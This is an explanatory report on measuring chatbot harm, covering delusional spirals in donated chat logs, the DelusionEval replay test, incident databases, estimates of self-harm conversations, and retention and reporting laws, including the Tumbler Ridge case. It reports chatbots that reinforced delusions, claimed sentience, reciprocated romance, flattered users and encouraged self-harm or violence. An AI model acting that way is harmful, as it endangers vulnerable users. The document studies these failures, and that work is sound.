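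Tests that use single prompts also miss harm that builds up over a long conversation. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) lists several tests that try to include it. In Spiral-Bench, Samuel Paech had models take part in simulated conversations, and every model reinforced delusions. Tim Hua tested models with simulated users who showed signs of psychosis. These tests are easy to repeat and put nobody at risk, but Moore and colleagues doubt that simulated conversations can match real ones, which depend on the details of a particular person's life.

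### Chat logs from 19 people

In data donation, users give researchers their own exported conversations. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysing 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. A delusional spiral is a conversation in which the user and the chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs. Some users thought they had discovered faster-than-light travel, and others thought they had awakened a conscious machine. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

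The researchers invited volunteers through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. They also received logs through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by AI, and journalists referred some participants. They left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no evidence of delusions.

There were nearly 400,000 messages, too many to read closely, so the researchers defined 28 behaviours and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label each message, given the three before it as context. In a check of 560 messages, the model's labels matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Two researchers also read every message flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent ones. They did not search the unflagged messages in the same way, so the logs may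 contain more of both.

The model classified 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as implying or claiming sentience. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in return within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Moore and colleagues present this as a correlation. Affection may keep people talking, but people who are already deeply involved may also be more likely to express it.

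When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged violence in a third of cases according to the paper's introduction and one of its charts, but in 17% according to the results section. The same chart shows that the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases, so the 17% may be that figure, reported as encouragement by mistake.

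Researchers can use logs like these to follow a spiral from one message to the next, which they can't do with safety signals or surveys. In one log, a user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. A monitoring system that looked only for requests about suicide could miss most of a conversation like this. The logs can suggest earlier warning signs, such as the chatbot claiming to be conscious or telling the user that their ideas have historic importance.

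The donated transcripts can't show how common delusional spirals are, because the researchers recruited people who reported harm and then excluded logs without delusions. They also can't show how well a warning sign predicts harm. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, but many unharmed users may do that too. If one user in 100,000 fell into a spiral and 5% of everyone else also treated the chatbot as sentient, only about one in 5,000 people who showed this sign would be in a spiral. Researchers would need logs from comparable unharmed users to find out which signs distinguish the two groups.

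Comparing these logs with ordinary traffic can mislead. The 69 confirmed suicidal messages make up about 0.03% of the messages the users sent, while OpenAI found possible signs of suicidal thinking in 0.05% of all ChatGPT messages. The lower rate doesn't show that users in delusional spirals were less suicidal than average, because OpenAI used a broader definition and some of the 19 users sent tens of thousands of messages about other things.

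People can also donate only text that someone has kept. Those who used temporary chats, or an app that deletes replies on delivery, may have little or nothing to give, so donated logs will tend to underrepresent the services and conversations that outsiders know least about. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers, but a provider that has kept only a category and a severity rating would have little to share.

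### Replaying donated conversations to newer models

DelusionEval uses logs from 18 people in the same collection to test newer models. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, typically about 19 messages long. They give a model the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and have it write the next reply. GPT-5.1 scores this reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then replace the new reply with the original and move on to the user's next message, so the real user never responds to anything the new model writes.

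| Share of replies showing the behaviour | Original chatbots | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Romantic or friendly attachment | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Flattery and excessive agreement | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Facilitating self-harm or violence | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original replies, yet it did much better when Moore and colleagues reran it on the same conversations. They expected this because they had chosen stretches in which the chatbot behaved badly. A new attempt will usually look better than one selected for its faults, even if the model is no safer. The fairest measure of GPT-5.4's progress on delusional content is therefore the fall from 50.3% in the GPT-4o rerun to 15.6%, rather than the fall from 86.2% in the original replies.

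The test also leaves out hidden instructions and memories of earlier conversations, which may have affected how the original ChatGPT behaved. If they made it behave worse, DelusionEval will underestimate how often the behaviours occur in real products.

Longer conversations made several problems worse. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added the 350 preceding messages. In a separate analysis that controlled for how often the chatbot had already shown each behaviour, 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional content by about 4 percentage points and the rate of attachment by about 6. A provider that tests its model only on short conversations could therefore underestimate the risk to the people who use it most.

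The researchers have not released the longer conversations because they could not reliably remove identifying details from so much text. Other teams can't repeat this part of the test without collecting long logs of their own.

Newer or larger models were not always safer. Within Anthropic's Claude family, attachment appeared in 13.6% of replies from the small Haiku 4.5 and 27.0% from the larger Opus 4.7. But GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of replies in the relevant stretches of conversation, compared with 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. The score averages over every user message in a stretch, including any that did not call for such a reply, so GPT-5.4 did not necessarily fail in the remaining cases.

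All these rates apply to conversations that had already gone badly. GPT-5.4 had to continue a conversation in which another chatbot had spent many messages encouraging a delusion. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.4 might rarely reach that point by itself. A low score also doesn't prove that a model would have kept the user out of a spiral, because the test doesn't include the earlier replies the model might have written.

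The sample is small and uneven, with 3 to 99 stretches from each person, but leaving out any one person did not reverse the main comparisons between model sizes and generations. The judge's accuracy is less certain, because the paper cites 77.9% agreement with human raters, the same figure that the earlier study reported for Gemini 3 Flash, but DelusionEval used GPT-5.1 as the judge. Microsoft's researchers used the DelusionEval conversations to test their own detectors on replies that real users had received.

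### Conversations shared by public link

Some users publish conversations by creating a link that anyone can open. One 2026 study drew on 100,342 of these shared chats, about 21 times the number in the 19 donated logs. Researchers don't have to recruit anyone or wait for the provider's permission to collect them. The provider hosts the page, so a shared chat is harder to fake than a screenshot.

Users choose which conversations to share, so even a large collection may not be representative. People may share a clever piece of code or a funny mistake, but few would publish a conversation about their own suicidal thoughts. Someone who receives a shocking reply, however, may share it because it is shocking.

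Suppose 0.15% of all conversations contain a harmful reply. A random sample of 100,342 conversations would include about 150 harmful ones. If users shared harmful conversations a tenth as often as others, the collection of shared links would include about 15, and if they shared them ten times as often, nearly 1,500. Adding more links would not reduce this bias.

Shared chats can supply unusual examples for testing a classifier and may reveal failures nobody had thought to look for. They seldom show what happened to the user afterwards. A service can't offer a lasting link to a conversation it has deleted, so products with zero data retention will be largely missing from collections of these chats.

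### What gets into an incident database

Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. Mengesha and colleagues used two of them, the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, to study chatbots and self-harm. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide which to include. The Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), takes articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them.

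An event must pass through six stages before it appears in either database. Someone must detect the harm and recognise that AI contributed to it. A record must then survive and reach a person who reports it, and whoever runs the database must find the report and accept it as relevant. If 30% of events passed each stage, only about 7 in 10,000 would appear in the database. Deleting the conversation makes a record less likely to survive and makes it harder to connect an injury with the chatbot.

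Mengesha and colleagues asked how many US conversations about suicide or self-harm involved a chatbot that encouraged it or failed to discourage it. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and compared 2024 with 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database: entries about individual people | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
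| OECD monitor: individual cases after removing duplicates | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated US conversations about suicide or self-harm | about 4 million | about 12 million |
| Estimated US conversations with an undesired reply | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |

The number of matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, but only six of the 12 entries for 2025 concerned individual people. Three covered safety tests of chatbots, and three described a general problem. One of the general entries was OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. The count can therefore rise when a company publishes a statistic about distress or a campaign group tests a chatbot.

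Duplicates caused an even larger increase in the OECD monitor. The monitor groups articles about the same event over four days, so a lawsuit or a long magazine feature published months later may appear as a new incident. After removing duplicates and general articles, the researchers were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

Both of the 2024 entries in the AI Incident Database concern a suicide. The estimate for the same year is 2.4 million conversations with a poor reply, most of which presumably did not lead to a death. The two entries are not a sample of those conversations, so they can't sensibly be scaled up to 2.4 million. These databases also give heavy coverage to dramatic events in English-speaking countries and very little to slow or private harm.

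### How 0.15% became four million conversations

Mengesha and colleagues found no complete public count of either the conversations or the undesired replies, so they built their estimate from OpenAI's figures and other public statistics:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. The researchers drew straight lines between such figures to fill in the missing months.
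2. About 18% of ChatGPT's users were in the United States.
3. ChatGPT received about 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots early in the period and about 60% later. Dividing by this share gave weekly US users of all chatbots, rising from about 34 million to 243 million.
4. Each week, 0.15% of these users had a conversation about suicide or self-harm. This is OpenAI's estimate from October 2025, applied to both years and to every chatbot.
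5. The chatbot's response was undesired in 60% of those conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December. These shares come from OpenAI's tests of its own models.

For January 2024, this gives 34 million × 0.0015, or about 51,000 conversations a week. Of these, 60%, or nearly 31,000, had an undesired response. Adding up the months produces the annual totals.

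Harm per exposure, measured as the share of self-harm conversations with an undesired response, fell by about 45%, from 60% (2.4 million of 4 million) to 33% (4 million of 12 million). The total number of undesired responses still rose by about two-thirds. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern, in which exposure grows but harm per exposure falls, "mitigating".

The drop depends almost entirely on the fifth assumption. If the true figure were twice OpenAI's 0.15%, the numbers of conversations and undesired responses would both double, and their ratio would stay the same. Errors in the number of users mostly cancel out too. The drop therefore mainly reflects OpenAI's finding that its newer models did better on its tests, weighted by how many people used chatbots each month.

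Because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for those tests, applying a 60% failure rate to every conversation about suicide probably overestimates the number of undesired responses. Other errors could make the estimate too low. OpenAI's tests scored individual replies, and a conversation with several replies has more chances to go wrong. The 0.15% also covers only users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, whereas the research question includes anyone seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

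Applying OpenAI's rates to all chatbots is an equally large assumption. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini as of May 2026. Companion apps are popular with teenagers, and their makers often design them to agree with users, so both the share of users in distress and the failure rate could be quite different. The method also assumes that every other chatbot improved when OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August and October 2025. Any error from that assumption grows as ChatGPT's share of users falls.

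Annual totals also don't show the sharp fall within 2025. Under the same assumptions, chatbots gave undesired responses in more than 600,000 US conversations in July 2025 but only about 126,000 in December, slightly fewer than in January 2024. The rise in the annual total from 2.4 million to 4 million would, on its own, suggest that the problem was still growing at the end of the year. Mengesha and colleagues note that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

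### The 58.6% weight

Mengesha and colleagues give the "mitigating" label a weight of 58.6%, "escalating" (harm per exposure also rising) 9.8%, and "unclassifiable" 31.6%. To calculate these weights, they allowed for error in each of the four totals, assuming that each harm figure was probably within a factor of two of the truth and each exposure figure within a factor of 1.5. They then used software to draw random values from those ranges many times and classify each result.

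Recalculated from the rounded totals, about 82% of the draws fall in "mitigating" and 14% in "escalating". In the remaining 4%, harm per exposure hardly changed. The researchers then reduce the weights according to how much the draws disagree about the direction of change. The difference between the "mitigating" and "escalating" shares, about 69% before rounding, becomes the total weight for all the classified results. "Mitigating" receives 86% of that weight, or about 59%, because it has 82 of the 96 percentage points with a clear direction. The 58.6% is thus a deliberately cautious score, not the probability that chatbots became safer.

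The factors of two and 1.5 are rough judgements. If each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of five, the weight on "mitigating" would fall to about 26%. The software also draws the harm and exposure figures independently, although the researchers calculated harm from exposure, so in its calculations an error in the number of users can affect one figure and not the other. The assumption about OpenAI's failure rates is much more important, but it has no range of its own.

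The AI Incident Database provides little independent support for Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of total harm. They say that the rise in entries points in the same direction as their estimate. But one of the 2025 entries was OpenAI's statement about suicidal users, and the estimate also relies on OpenAI's figures. Growing press interest could also have increased the number of entries even if the number of harmful replies had stayed the same.

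Mengesha and colleagues' estimate for self-driving vehicles has a much firmer basis, because a US regulator requires companies to report certain crashes. The regulator recorded 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. They gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

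## Laws on deleting, keeping and reporting chatbot conversations

No law produces figures for chatbots comparable to those from US crash reports for self-driving cars. Some laws push companies to delete conversations, while others make them keep or report certain ones, usually for reasons that have little to do with measuring harm.

### Deletion under European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person. Article 5 limits a company to the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, a rule called data minimisation. A second rule, storage limitation, requires the company to delete the data or remove whatever identifies the person once it no longer needs to know who they are.

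The GDPR sets no fixed retention period. A provider can keep conversations for safety monitoring if it can justify the purpose and the length of time. OpenAI and Anthropic chose the 30-day limit they commonly use, and a regulator could ask why ten days wouldn't be enough. Article 5 permits longer storage for research and statistics, with safeguards. The GDPR therefore doesn't require zero data retention (ZDR), although a provider that keeps no conversations has less to justify.

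When a clinic builds an assistant on a provider's model, the clinic is usually the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data. The provider is its "processor" and follows the clinic's instructions. If the provider keeps patients' messages for its own safety research, it becomes a controller for that work and needs its own legal basis.

Article 9 of the GDPR allows a company to use sensitive data, including data about mental health, only under one of ten exceptions. The company's "legitimate interests", a common legal basis for security monitoring, are not among them. A record such as "user 48213, suicide risk, high" reveals information about a person's mental health even after the provider has deleted the conversation, so the record may need the same protection as the conversation. Using a number instead of a name doesn't help if the provider can link the number to an account.

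A mistaken flag may also need protection under Article 9 of the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that Article 9 applies whether or not the information is correct. A novelist whose thriller triggers a suicide flag would then have the same rights over that record as a user who is at risk of suicide.

The exceptions are poorly suited to suicide monitoring. A provider can ask users for explicit consent, but some will refuse. It can use health data to protect someone's life only if that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and an adult using a chatbot is usually capable. An EU or national law could permit the monitoring on grounds of substantial public interest. The GDPR does not cover totals that nobody can trace to a person, and differential privacy helps prevent such tracing. However, the software that produces the totals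 still has to process the sensitive text first.

### The New York Times order

A court can override a company's deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023. The newspaper and other publishers later complained that OpenAI was deleting chats that might contain their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

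The order covered chats that users had deleted, temporary chats and ordinary API traffic. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, and it did not affect zero-data-retention (ZDR) traffic. Someone who discussed an illness in a temporary chat that June could no longer count on OpenAI deleting the chat within 30 days.

In October 2025, Wang issued an order ending OpenAI's duty to save new material as of 26 September. The company still had to keep what it had already saved, along with data from certain accounts the publishers had identified. While the duty was in force, OpenAI held an unusually complete record of consumer chats, including many that users had wanted to erase. But it said that only a small legal and security team could access the preserved data, and only to meet its legal obligations, so the record was not available for safety research.

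The publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered 20 million, drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats, arguing that 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

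At a harm rate of 0.15%, a random sample of that size would contain about 30,000 harmful conversations, enough to measure the rate to within about 1% of its value if reviewers could label the conversations accurately. But the publishers obtained the chats to look for copied journalism, and the court restricted other uses. The sample also can't represent chats that OpenAI had deleted before the 2025 order.

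### Reporting images of child sexual abuse

In the United States, section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires an online service with actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. This duty applies whatever the service's retention policy. A large company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that.

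The same section states that companies do not have to monitor users or search for the material. One reason is that if Congress made companies search private files, courts might treat them as agents of the police, who normally need a warrant, and exclude the evidence as unconstitutionally obtained. A company that does not search will seldom gain the knowledge that triggers the duty to report, but many companies search voluntarily. OpenAI, for example, uses software from the child-safety organisation Thorn to check uploads to its image tools.

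The reporting duty is also why OpenAI keeps flagged images even for customers with ZDR. A classifier can mistake a parent's bath-time photograph for abuse, so a person has to look at the image before the company reports it. If OpenAI deleted the image right after processing the request, neither the reviewer nor the police would have anything to examine. The law requires the company to preserve reported material for a year after the report, but doesn't explicitly require it to keep a flagged image before then.

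OpenAI's exception covers only images, so it would not preserve a sexual message that a companion app wrote to a child, although the message may do serious harm.

The resulting statistics count reports. In a letter published by US Senator Jeanne Shaheen, OpenAI listed 947 reports covering 3,252 pieces of content for the first half of 2024. OpenAI cautions in its report for the first half of 2025 that several reports may concern the same user or file and that the total includes follow-up reports, so readers cannot work out how many people were involved. Calculating a rate would also require the number of images checked and the share of abuse images that the software missed.

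Developers can't easily measure that share because possessing or creating this material is illegal in the United States. OpenAI notes that the law prevents it from using even simulated examples to test its models for weaknesses. For most other harms, a company can write test cases and count how many its classifier catches.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

Federal law imposes no comparable duty to report a ChatGPT user who appears to be planning violence. The Decoder article *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI suspended the accounts of people who made such requests but did not report them to the authorities, and was not legally required to. OpenAI set its own policy on when to call the police, and a mass shooting in Canada brought that policy under scrutiny.

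In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar. Staff reviewed the account and banned it for breaking the company's rules on violence, but OpenAI did not inform the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

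Two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canadian ministers that the company had not found the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred, and mental-health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account it had banned under the new criteria.

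O'Leary said the work with experts took place "several months" before the letter. OpenAI may therefore have begun loosening its criteria before the attack without rechecking accounts it had already banned. In March, CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been asked to recheck its old flagged cases. A company can do that only if it still has the text or the reviewers' notes.

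After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. Mark Follman, a journalist at the magazine Mother Jones, reviewed large parts of both accounts' histories and found lengthy violent fantasies and discussions of firearms. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI had not told Follman whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

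British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police but its leaders refused (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). No court has tested that claim. The province's privacy commissioner separately ordered OpenAI to produce records. In October, CityNews reported that the company was contesting the order in court (*OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

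On 3 December, US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs under seal but allowed the parties to redact weapons guidance. Most of the remaining material was due to become public on 8 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that Corley called ChatGPT's responses to a user who identified herself as a minor with mental-health problems "a central issue" in the lawsuits.

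Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which limits when online services may disclose users' communications, applies to ChatGPT. Her decision concerned only whether to seal the logs, so another court might reach a different conclusion. Whether the Act applies could also affect reporting duties, because section 2258A uses the same legal categories as the Act to define which services must report child abuse images.

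### What would have remained without the text

ChatGPT's consumer plans never had zero data retention (ZDR). If OpenAI had deleted Van Rootselaar's conversations immediately and kept only a safety signal marked "violence, high", it could still have banned the account in June 2025. But its reviewers could not have judged whether she was planning an attack, writing fiction or describing a fear, and they could have given the police little more than an account name, a category and a date.

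After the attack, OpenAI might have found both accounts through their registration details, and login records would have shown when she used them. But the company could not have known what ChatGPT had told her. Police might have recovered some conversations from her devices, if the app had stored them there. Otherwise the lawsuits would have had to proceed without the replies they concerned, and OpenAI would have lost any passages in which ChatGPT refused or urged her to get help.

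Keeping the text did not prevent the attack, however. OpenAI's classifier flagged the attacker's first account in June 2025, and staff could read the flagged text. British Columbia's complaint is about their decision not to call the police. A longer retention period would not have changed that decision about the first account, and nobody can be sure that a call would have stopped her.

OpenAI has since reported more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. Even with one, an increase could come from looser criteria, more users, better detection or more people planning violence. Dividing referrals by users would give a referral rate, but it would change whenever OpenAI changed its threshold. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti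 e tutele per i minori* reports that OpenAI will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and then one every six months.

Canada's Bill C-34, which had not passed as of late September 2026, would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have procedures for crises involving suicide or violence (CityNews, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). Companies would also have to publish safety plans with evidence that their measures work (Bruno, *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, 2026). That evidence could include a harm rate, if the regulator accepts it.

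The bill may exclude much of the business traffic that companies delete. It covers publicly accessible systems that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship. The law firm Osler concludes in *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* that this probably excludes an assistant available only to an organisation's own staff. A companion app built on a model with zero data retention (ZDR) could still be covered.

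A separate Canadian bill would require electronic service providers to keep more metadata about their customers, such as when someone used a service. The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026) reported in November that the House of Commons had approved the bill and the Senate had proposed amendments. If the bill applied to chatbots, investigators would have more records of who used them and when, but still no record of the replies.

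### Incident reports under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some companies to look for harm after they release a product. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. Articles 72 and 73 require providers of "high-risk" systems to analyse how their products perform in use and report serious incidents to national authorities.

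High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. An ordinary companion app does not automatically qualify, but a clinic's assistant might if it counts as a medical device. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, as The National Law Review reported that July in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, follows a separate timetable.

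| Duty | Start date | What the company must produce |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; the Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026 | A report on each serious incident |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Monitoring data and a report on each serious incident |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | The same |
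| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026; annual reports from 1 July 2027 | The number of crisis referrals, and a description of safety procedures |

Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the systemic-risk rules.

Under the Act, serious incidents include a death or serious harm to someone's health that an AI system directly or indirectly caused. A dangerous reply that the user ignored would not qualify. For high-risk systems, the company generally must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone died.

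A provider that deletes replies still has these duties, but it may never learn that it has something to report. Suppose a patient takes a dangerous dose suggested by a clinic's chatbot and is admitted to hospital. If the patient doesn't mention the chatbot and nobody has a copy of the reply, the clinic and the provider have no reason to connect the injury with the chatbot.

Measure 3.5 of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives more detail on monitoring. Its suggested methods include user feedback and anonymous reporting channels, which can both work without a central archive of conversations. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither the code nor Article 72 specifies how to analyse the data. They add that incident reports go to different parts of the EU system, and that no rule requires anyone to combine or publish them. The authorities could at most count reported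 incidents. To calculate a rate, they would also need figures for use and for unreported incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues consider California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, even narrower. Both laws apply to a handful of the largest developers and concern catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. A chatbot that encourages one person to stop eating would not meet either law's threshold.

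### California's count of crisis referrals

SB 243, which California's governor signed in October 2025, deals directly with harm to users. It covers chatbots that can meet someone's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and excludes those used only for customer service. The law places duties on the "operator", the company that offers the chatbot to people in California. The operator may be a deployer using another company's model.

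In California, an operator must have a procedure to prevent its chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, the operator must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these referrals it made in the previous calendar year. It must also describe its procedures and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking. The report can't contain personal information, and the office will publish the data on its website.

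An app can comply without keeping any text. Each time it shows a crisis line's number, it adds one to a counter.

The total number of referrals will be hard to interpret. Suppose users express suicidal thoughts in 4,000 conversations on each of two apps. The first app refers users to a crisis line in 3,600 of these conversations and the second in 400. On the state's website, the first app would appear to have nine times as many users in crisis, although the second failed to make a referral in 90% of these conversations.

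An operator could make the number of referrals more informative by also publishing the total number of conversations and using a separate check to estimate how many involved suicidal thoughts. Dividing referrals by that estimate would give a referral rate. This rate would still not measure harm, because a chatbot can display a crisis line's number and encourage self-harm in the next sentence.

### Mandatory transparency reports

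Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University that AI companies publish regular reports, as social media companies do. Each company would define each kind of harmful output, explain how it looked for such outputs, state how often users encountered them and assess how well its safeguards worked.

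Narayanan and Kapoor argued that public reporting matters more for chatbots than for social media because outsiders can't see the conversations. Tests before release don't show what people will ask or whether they will rely on the answers. The two wanted lawmakers to require reporting if companies would not publish the figures voluntarily.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that companies could produce statistics without checking every conversation, because a small sample is enough. Software could pick out the relevant topics before experts judged the replies. For example, it could find conversations about medicines, and a doctor could then decide whether the advice was wrong. This approach is sound for common harms, but measuring a rare one may require tens of thousands of conversations.

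Their proposal also assumes that someone may read the sample. They accepted that reporting is infeasible when people run open models on their own devices, and the same problem arises when a provider deletes replies after delivery. A law could require companies to publish automated counts for such traffic, but the counts would depend heavily on which classifier each company chose, as the results did in Microsoft's comparison of four detectors.

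A useful law would have to require companies to report error rates as well as totals. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. A similar rule for chatbots would need to specify the denominator, the sample size and the share of traffic for which no text exists, because otherwise two companies could both report 0.1% and mean different things.

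### The privacy case against wider scanning

Opponents of wider scanning object that it puts everyone under surveillance to find a very small number of dangerous people. Suppose 900 million people use a chatbot each week and one in a million is preparing an attack. A classifier that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of other users would flag about 810 of the 900 attackers and 900,000 innocent people. Checking the false flags at two minutes each would keep 750 reviewers busy full time, and strangers would have read the private conversations of all those innocent people.

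Mistaken reports can have serious consequences. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that automated searches for child abuse images had caught parents who photographed their child in the bath. A mistaken report of planned violence could bring armed police to the home of someone who was writing a screenplay. People who know that a chatbot may report them may also stop telling it about violent or suicidal thoughts, including people it might have persuaded to seek help.

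Police, litigants and thieves can also seek stored conversations for other purposes. Matt Hatfield of the Canadian group OpenMedia told The Korea Times that no democracy should force services to keep a "filing cabinet" of data on people suspected of no crime. He was criticising Canada's metadata bill, but chat logs reveal far more than metadata. The New York Times order showed that a copyright dispute can lead a chatbot provider to keep conversations that users thought they had deleted.

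Bruno, a cybersecurity expert who supports Bill C-34, agrees that reporting every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. But he objects to reporting thresholds that nobody outside the company can examine. A regulator could inspect the criteria, the number of flags and the share that reviewers dismissed, and it wouldn't need to receive any customer's conversation to do so.

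These objections are strongest against scanning that identifies people. To warn the police about an attacker, a company has to check everyone and keep track of who they are. It can estimate a harm rate from a random sample with the names removed, without ever needing to act against anyone in the sample. Those people still lose some privacy, since a detailed account of an illness or a divorce may identify them without a name. But at a service with 100 million conversations a week, a reader checking a sample of 64,000 would see fewer than one in 1,500.
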